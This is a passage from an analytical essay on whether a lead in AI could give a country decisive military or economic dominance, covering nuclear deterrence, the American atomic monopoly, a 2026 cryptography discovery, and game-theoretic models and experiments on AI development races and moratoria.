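Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles and their crews, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. As evidence that defences can work, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. However, more than half of those weapons were slow drones. Intercepting 99% is also a very good result against conventional explosives, but the three weapons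 that got through would have been catastrophic if they had been nuclear.

The calculation above treats each warhead's fate as independent, which favours the defender. If the attacker could disable the system that sends launch orders, all 600 might fail together. But the attacker could be wrong about having found such a weakness, and it couldn't rehearse the strike. Even a true 99% chance of success would help only if the attacker's leaders believed it, and they would have to risk their cities on a system that had never been tried in war, probably on the advice of the AI that designed it.

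AI could make deterrence less stable without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if a country suspects its rival can find its nuclear weapons, it may keep those weapons ready to launch at short notice and treat ambiguous signals as an attack. Faster weapons would also leave commanders less time to check whether a warning was genuine. So even a lead far too small to win a nuclear war could make one more likely. A country that feared falling behind might even attack first.

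Missile defence is a slower way to avoid retaliation than striking first. The leader could build interceptors until its rival's threats no longer worried it, but the rival would see this happening and could add warheads or find other ways to deliver them. The leader would need to keep building defences faster than its rival could develop ways to get past them.

### The will to use it in time

Many governments would refuse to take any of Arbel and Tokson's routes to permanent victory, such as conquest or a threat of annihilation, against a rival that had not attacked them. A leader that hesitates until the follower catches up loses its advantage without having used it.

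AI might make such decisions easier. A government that would never bomb another country's cities might be willing to switch off that country's power grid or take over its data centres. The government could also use its lead to make demands without having to carry out a threat. Aschenbrenner similarly wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world.

Governments also differ in their willingness to use a decisive advantage, and Amodei's argument depends on this difference. He fears what the Chinese government would do with an advantage that he thinks democracies would use responsibly. Shultz objects that the United States is the country now relying on AI for military dominance. Chinese officials may therefore see an American lead much as Amodei sees a Chinese one, and neither side can prove that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage.

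### The American atomic monopoly

Aschenbrenner compares the arrival of superintelligence with the beginning of the atomic era. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, the United States had the most powerful weapon ever built while its main rival had none. That lead was about seven times as long as China's average lag in AI, but the United States did not come to dominate the Soviet Union or the world.

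One reason was that it had very few bombs. Figures the US government later declassified put the stockpile at 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, so it became large only as the monopoly ended. Crews had to assemble each early bomb by hand, and only a small number of specially modified aircraft could carry one.

Atomic bombs might not have won a war against the Soviet Union even then. In May 1949 a committee led by the American general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The United States had reduced its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so it would have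 struggled to stop an invasion or occupy a defeated Soviet Union.

American leaders also lacked the will to exploit their nuclear monopoly. A few public figures proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had a bomb, but President Truman never adopted the idea. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused because the plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working.

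The American nuclear monopoly probably made Soviet leaders more cautious about attacking Western Europe, though historians disagree about how much. It did not stop them from tightening their hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Americans also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one less than two months later.

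Even the nuclear nonproliferation regime that Aschenbrenner wants to imitate came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Countries began signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1968, and the Soviet Union had helped to draft it. American power was important to the treaty's success, but so was the agreement of a rival with thousands of warheads.

AI could differ from the atomic bomb. Each bomb needed uranium or plutonium that took months to make, whereas a company can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it has within hours. A bomb couldn't help design the next bomb or solve the shortage of aircraft, but superintelligent AI might speed up every step that delayed the United States. An advantage in hacking or persuasion would also give a government options other than destroying cities.

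Other differences make domination harder today. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with until 1949, while China now has hundreds and Russia has thousands. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, whereas the leader in AI appears to be only several months ahead. Atomic history is also a single case with a particular leader. We can't infer from it what Stalin would have done with a four-year monopoly, which is closer to what worries Amodei.

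### What a temporary codebreaking advantage is worth

Late in 2026, AI produced something closer to a secret weapon. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that keep online communication secure. The mathematics of these methods is itself at fault, so a software update that keeps the same method can't remove the weaknesses. They don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

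Both companies reported their findings to the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, advised an immediate move to post-quantum encryption. The companies are keeping their methods secret, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), and have restricted access to the research, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). They also plan to move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

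The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the government's involvement to a secret regulatory regime. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

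The value of such a discovery depends on how long others take to make it and how long everyone takes to change their encryption. Suppose a rival needs seven months to find the same weakness, and replacing vulnerable systems takes 24 months. A government that kept the discovery secret could read its rival's messages for seven months without being exposed itself. But it couldn't tell its banks, hospitals and power companies to change their systems without revealing that something was wrong, so most of them would still be vulnerable when the rival caught up.

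If the government warned everyone on the first day, its own country would be exposed for 17 months, from month 7 to month 24. The rival would hear the warning too and could start replacing its own systems at the same time. It would also learn that there was something to look for, which might shorten its seven months. The government's country would avoid exposure entirely only if it finished the replacement within seven months. Anthropic and OpenAI's deadline of mid-2027 is about seven months after the NSA's warning, but much of the rest of the economy will probably take longer.

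The US government gave up some of the value of secrecy for better protection when it issued a public warning. It may have judged that others would soon find the weaknesses. Two American companies had already found them separately, and they noted in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

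A short lead in codebreaking can still have lasting effects. Intelligence agencies can store encrypted messages they can't yet read. If a new method lets them recover the keys, they can read years of old messages even after the senders have changed their encryption. Outsiders don't know whether the weaknesses allow this or whether any agency has used them.

Forces also have to act on what they know of the enemy's plans. In the Second World War, reading German messages helped Britain find submarines and plan operations, but armies and navies still had to fight. The advantage lasted only as long as Germany failed to realise that its messages were being read. If the new weaknesses are similar, being first gave the United States a valuable but temporary advantage, well short of domination.

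The two companies gained little from the discovery. Neither had it to itself, neither is selling it, and the government quickly became involved in deciding what they could disclose. If AI produces more discoveries of this kind, a company's lead may become a national lead before the company can profit from it. That also means the military value of American AI depends on how well the government and the companies work together.

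### Outcomes short of domination

In *Foreign Affairs*, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds, based on three questions with two answers each: whether AI soon becomes superintelligent or stays more limited, whether catching up is easy or hard for followers, and whether China is really racing to the frontier or concentrating on other things. The framework is useful because it separates questions that people often combine when they argue about domination. If we set aside China's intentions, we can estimate what a lead would be worth in each of the four remaining cases.

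| AI's development | Catching up | Likely value of a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence soon | Hard | Possibly decisive |
| Superintelligence soon | Easy | Very large, but only until followers catch up |
| More limited AI | Hard | A lasting advantage of moderate size |
| More limited AI | Easy | Small and brief, so adoption matters more |

Domination is a serious possibility only in the first row, which covers two of the eight worlds. The worlds may not be equally likely, so its probability isn't necessarily two in eight. Even in the first row, the leader would have to build factories, contend with nuclear weapons and overcome its own reluctance to dominate. In the second row, the leader could do lasting harm or good before anyone caught up.

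The policies that suit these worlds also conflict. If superintelligence is near and followers can't copy it, a government has a strong reason to protect the leading laboratories' secrets. If AI stays limited and is easy to copy, the same secrecy would slow its adoption at home for little benefit. A government that doesn't know which world it is in has to choose policies that would not be disastrous in any of them.

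Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden, uses "uneven bipolarity" to describe a world with two AI powers, the United States and China, whose strengths are unequal. Neither has to be ahead in everything, which fits the argument he and Mitre make that several races are happening at once, with the United States stronger in innovation than in putting AI to use.

In Anthropic's less favourable scenario for 2028, American models are still slightly better, but China has adopted its own faster in its economy and armed forces, and Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world. Anthropic considers model intelligence more important than the other three areas of competition it identifies, which are adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability. But it concedes that faster adoption could outweigh a modest deficit in intelligence.

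Political power can also come from supplying AI to other countries. A government whose hospitals, banks and ministries run on foreign models would have to consider that the supplier could cut it off or raise its prices. This gives the supplier influence in proportion to how many customers it has and how hard it is for them to switch. Open-weight models weaken that influence, because the supplier can't take back a downloaded copy.

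Between two unequal powers, a temporary military lead matters most if a crisis happens while it lasts. If the leader gets an exclusive hacking ability once every three years and keeps it for seven months each time, a crisis at a random date has a 19% chance of falling within one of those periods. But governments can influence when a crisis happens. A leader that knows it has such an ability may press its demands while the ability lasts, and a follower that suspects this may try to wait.

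## How beliefs about the prize change the decision to race

Nobody knows yet how much a lead in AI will be worth, but companies and governments have to decide now how hard to compete for it, so they act on what they believe about the prize. If they believe second place is worth almost nothing, they may take risks that would make no sense for a smaller reward.

### The gap between first and second prize

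The economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen worked out the basic logic in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). They considered a firm that pays workers by rank, as when two managers compete for one promotion, and not by how much each produces. Output is effort plus luck, and the worker who produces more gets the first prize. Each worker keeps adding effort until:

increase in the chance of winning × (first prize − second prize) = cost of the extra effort

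Suppose two workers compete for a prize, and each extra hour of work a week raises a worker's chance of winning by one percentage point. The first extra hour costs the worker $50 in lost leisure, and each later hour costs $50 more than the one before. If the winner gets $60,000 and the loser $40,000, another hour is worth $200, so the worker stops after four. If the winner gets $100,000 and the loser nothing, another hour is worth $1,000, so the worker stops after twenty. Both workers reason this way, so each still has a 50% chance of winning. Average pay is $50,000 in either case, so the extra sixteen hours benefit the firm but not the workers.

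The extra effort in the AI race may benefit other people if it goes into research, but they may lose if a company gets ahead by skipping safety tests.

A winner-take-all prize can also make a bad gamble attractive. Suppose a company expects its rival to produce a model with a quality of 100. The company can use a reliable method that gives 95, or a risky one that has a 40% chance of giving 110 and otherwise gives 50, for an average of 74. If customers pay in proportion to quality, the company should choose the reliable method. If only the better model earns anything, the reliable method earns nothing, while the risky one has a 40% chance of winning the whole prize.

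*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) summarises studies in which participants often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. The effect depended on the details of the contest and on whether participants had won or lost before.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI safety. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and precautions slow it down:

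score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which makes the contest winner-take-all.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, the equilibrium is:

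s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that is greater than 1

They also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
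|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity increases the danger in every column, because a team loses more if a rival wins. Adding teams usually increases it too, because a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, and each of five teams is less likely to win than each of two. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

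Information also makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know nothing all choose the same level of safety. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking fewer precautions, and teams that know they are close have a reason to undercut each other on safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 3, the chance of disaster is zero if they know nothing, 15% if each knows its own capability, and 30% if both know everything. Public rankings of AI models could therefore add to the pressure on companies to take fewer precautions, but secrecy makes agreements between rivals harder to reach.

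*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still be rational for a firm if it would face much the same danger from its rivals after dropping out.

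Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is no worse than losing to the most hated rival. Most people would consider human extinction far worse than coming second, and a model that leaves this out will make racing look too attractive.

### The moratorium model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a catastrophe worse than losing the race. The researchers wanted to test the common claim that a moratorium on superintelligence is against every country's self-interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

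Two countries each choose to race or to pause. If they make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning follows the logit form:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and σ is the uncertainty. When σ is close to zero, even a tiny advantage guarantees victory, as in a sprint.

A country that pauses has a safety level, s, of 1. A country that races has an s of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Racing alone gives it a boost, B, which changes its chance of winning:

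B = (1 − s) / σ

chance of winning if it races alone = P / (P + (1 − P) × e^(−B))

chance of winning if it pauses alone = P / (P + (1 − P) × e^B)

For the follower, P and 1 − P change places. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both countries C. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if second place is as good as first to 1 if the winner takes everything. The expected payoff is:

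chance of winning × [own s − (1 − own s) × C] + chance of losing × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s) × C]

The 15% is a rough figure that Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In these surveys, median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5%, but many respondents give at least a 10% chance to outcomes that severe, such as a permanent loss of human control.

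### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented odds to show how the size of the prize affects the decision. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, and one can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80% by racing while the other pauses. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, whoever wins. For now, a catastrophe is worth 0, the same as losing everything.

pausing: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − W) = 1 − 0.5W

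racing alone: 0.85 × [0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − W)] = 0.85 − 0.17W

Racing is the better choice only if 0.33W is more than 0.15, so W must be more than about 0.45. A country that expects second place to be worth 70% of first (a W of 0.3) should pause, and one that expects it to be worth 30% (a W of 0.7) should race. If the danger arises only when the racing country wins, as Roussel and colleagues assume, the threshold is 0.40.

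If a catastrophe is worse than total defeat, the threshold is multiplied by 1 + C. A C of 1 means that catastrophe is as far below total defeat as victory is above it.

| Risk of catastrophe from racing | W needed if C = 0 | W needed if C = 1 | W needed if C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.63 | racing never pays |
| 15% | 0.45 | 0.91 | racing never pays |
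| 20% | 0.59 | racing never pays | racing never pays |
| 30% | 0.83 | racing never pays | racing never pays |

Two governments that agree about the prize could still choose differently if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 15%. In this example, starting a race is never worthwhile if the risk is above 37.5%, even for a country that expects the winner to take all and considers catastrophe no worse than defeat.

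A Lowy Institute commentary claims that countries would race even at very high risk. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's victory more. In an ordinary market, it says, nobody would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. In the example, a country facing a 50% risk with a W of 1 wouldn't start the race, and it would join a rival already racing only if C were below 0.5. So the suicide region exists in this example only for governments that consider catastrophe not much worse than defeat.

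### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, each prefers to pause if the other does but to race if the other races, so either outcome is stable. For two evenly matched countries, their formulas give these ranges for C:

| W | σ | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
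| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | never | up to 2.0 | above 2.0 |

In the bottom row, neither country would start a race, whatever it thought of the danger. But with C below 2, each would still race if it expected the other to. A small prize therefore removes the temptation to race first, but a country may still race for fear of being left behind.

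The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when the leader has a clear advantage. With Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries pause. The follower can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing, so it does. The leader still prefers to pause, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add to the danger.

In the model, one country always wins, even when both pause, because their chances add up to 100%. A "pause" is therefore closer to careful development than to no development. For the same reason, σ can't represent the possibility that nobody manages to build superintelligence. It works more like luck than like uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, which is how Roussel and colleagues describe it.

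They also argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people are more worried about losing control. Their evidence includes opinion polls, an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. These are signs that the perceived C has risen. Whether governments have moved closer to pausing also depends on what they now think of the prize. President Trump, for example, has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

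### RAND's game, and what it means to pause

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted a mathematically neutral model that people on both sides of the policy debate could use. Two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first country to do so gets A, the second gets B, and both pay a cost, c, if either has accelerated. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is x, which is less than 50%. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if:

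(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

As in Lazear and Rosen's tournament, the decision depends on the gap between the prizes. If this condition holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by accelerating but both would be better off at the baseline pace. If A = 1, B = 1 − W, x = 0.2 and c = 0.15, which roughly match the illustrative calculation, a country gains by accelerating when W is above 0.5.

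If c is large enough to reverse the inequality, both countries staying at the baseline pace and both accelerating are stable outcomes. In RAND's game, one country's acceleration imposes the entire cost on both, so the other adds no further cost by accelerating too. This is a strong assumption, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two reckless projects might be more dangerous than one. Under their assumption, no cost is high enough to make a country hold back once it expects its rival to accelerate. They conclude that countries need ways to check each other's activities.

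Both RAND's game and the moratorium model assume that somebody will win even if both sides are careful. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes instead that if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence. Pausing together is then stable if the risk of catastrophe is at least:

value of winning / (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of it is enough to justify a complete halt by both sides. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. How bad losing would be doesn't affect this calculation, because neither side loses if neither builds. The belief that losing would be terrible is therefore a reason to worry about cheating, but not by itself a reason to reject a halt that both sides observe.

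### How people and language models play

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a simple development race. In each round, each participant chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also gave them 2.4 or 2.0 points immediately, depending on the rival's choice, while Safe gave 1.0 or 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and participants didn't know when it would end.

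Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, however small the margin. Players who tied shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, unplanned analysis, people were more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind or when their rival had just chosen it. Among participants who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe.

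The rules explain some of this. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who also stays Safe for nine rounds ties and gets 59 points. A single Unsafe choice wins the race and, even with a maximum risk of 90%, carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player averages 99 points. If both players always choose Unsafe under the same maximum, they average about 7 points each.

Players who expect to lose have little reason to choose Safe, because setbacks happen only to those who win or tie. What Fernández Domingos and Han call fear of falling behind may therefore be a sensible response to the rules of the game, although a real AI catastrophe would also harm the loser.

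In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. They recorded the moves of 60 players for each model and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
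| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not play as people did. Pham and colleagues used clustering to find eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. All of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two of the patterns.

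A model may rarely choose Unsafe because it doesn't understand the game, rather than because it is cautious. Pham and colleagues tested this on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Changing the story around the game could also change its choices when the letter P stood for Safe, but not when Q did.

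Both experiments used a winner-take-all rule throughout, so they can't show whether people or models race harder when they believe the winner takes everything. They do show how readily one side's risk-taking can spread to the other under such a rule.

### When the belief creates the race

Political scientists call a related problem the security dilemma. A country that arms itself for protection can frighten its rival into doing the same, and both end up less safe. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and this is hard with AI because a data centre that serves hospitals looks much like one that trains a system for war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead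 and what the other intends.

In the moratorium model, beliefs about the prize make this worse. Take two evenly matched countries with a σ of 0.1 and a C of 3, which puts them in the Trust world. If W is 0.7, a country should pause if it thinks there is at least a 23% chance that its rival will pause too. If W is 1, that threshold rises to 48%. A country that sees a one-in-three chance of its rival pausing should therefore pause in the first case and race in the second.

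Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, or public statements that China means to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of this race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the United States acts as if the story is true.

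Roussel and colleagues note, however, that critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan doesn't establish what the Chinese government wants, and a secret government project would be hard for outsiders to detect.

Katja Grace, who has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the technology's risks, makes the more basic objection that people can race even when the situation doesn't reward racing. She compares them to chess champions playing chess in a room where all the prizes are for checkers. They may play with skill and determination, but they have misunderstood what they can win. She also compares AI to a Trojan horse that several cities are hurrying to drag through their gates. A city that sees a rival pull one in still doesn't know whether the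 horse contains treasure or enemy soldiers.

On this view, companies' enormous spending on AI is evidence of what they believe about the prize, but not of what the prize actually is. This matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on everyone else and, assuming that rivals will never stop, to justify not even trying to negotiate.

Grace's argument is strongest when a country is deciding whether to start a race. In the Trust world, once a rival is racing, even by mistake, a country that would rather pause can do better by racing too. Its response will then seem to confirm the rival's original fears.

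### Sabotage and pre-emption

A follower that can't win the race might try to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence on this basis called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating as far as physical attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter governments from trying.

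Whether sabotage is worthwhile depends on what the follower thinks it will lose. Here is another calculation with invented numbers. The follower gets 1 − W if it lets the leader win and 0.5 if it stops the leader and restores equality. Sabotage has a 60% chance of success, and retaliation costs the follower 0.2 on average. It pays if:

0.6 × [0.5 − (1 − W)] > 0.2

Sabotage is worthwhile only if W is above 0.83. A follower that expects to lose 60% of the prize should therefore not attack, but one that expects to lose all of it should. If sabotage had only a 30% chance of success, it would never be worthwhile at this cost.

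A leader that keeps announcing that the winner will take everything gives its rivals a reason to attack it. Rivals can deter the leader by threatening sabotage only if the threat is believable, and Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it is. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking a nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless research.

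They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. States have started preventive wars because they feared a rival's growing power, and the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, would be especially dangerous.

The threat of sabotage can also backfire. A country that fears it might hide its data centres, which would make any agreement harder to check. It might also hurry to finish before its rival could act. Deterrence would hold only if each side could see enough of the other's work to know that the other was not close to a decisive advantage.

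### Reasons for speed when the winner doesn't take all

People who don't believe the prize is winner-take-all can also have reason to hurry. Andrew Ng thinks the rewards are proportionate and still wants the United States to stay ahead. Similarly, a worker who is paid a fixed amount for each item earns more by working quickly, even with no reason to gamble on beating a colleague.

RAND's game has a second version that includes such gains. AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and p is the chance that it does not. Until it arrives, countries earn money from ordinary AI progress. If accelerating alone brings a country an extra return of G per round, it pays when:

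(0.5 − x) × (A − B) + G × p / (1 − p) > c

Suppose each round is a year and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given round, so p / (1 − p) is 9. Suppose also that the first and second prizes are only 10 points apart, x is 0.2 and c is 15. The race for AGI is then worth 3 points, far too little to justify the risk. But an extra 1.5 points a year from better products and services adds 13.5, and the total of 16.5 is enough to justify accelerating.

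This is a serious objection to the idea that disproving the winner-take-all view would end the race. How strong it is depends on where the extra speed comes from. A country can earn these returns by building more power stations or helping hospitals adopt AI, neither of which requires weaker safety tests. By definition, RAND's accelerated strategy gives less priority to reducing risk, so the game can't separate the effect of moving faster from the effect of that lower priority.

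Another argument for speed is that a large lead gives the leader time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this in one respect. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team's safety level is:

s = lead / enmity, or 1 if that is greater than 1

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows the leader a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the follower would have to reduce its own safety to below 0.3, which would give it a payoff of less than 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it has no reason to try. A lead of 0.5 allows the leader to be completely safe, but if enmity is 1, the leader needs twice that lead. The belief that second place is worthless therefore makes a given lead allow much less safety.

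Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in practical terms. He wanted the United States to enforce safety rules on other countries and to spend part of a "healthy lead" on extra safety work during an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would neither attack first nor reject the rules. The follower in the Subversion world poses a similar problem because it races in response to the leader's caution.

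They also doubt that the American government would use its lead for safety. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would do what people intend. A lead lets a government slow down, but one that sees the race as winner-take-all may prefer to get further ahead.
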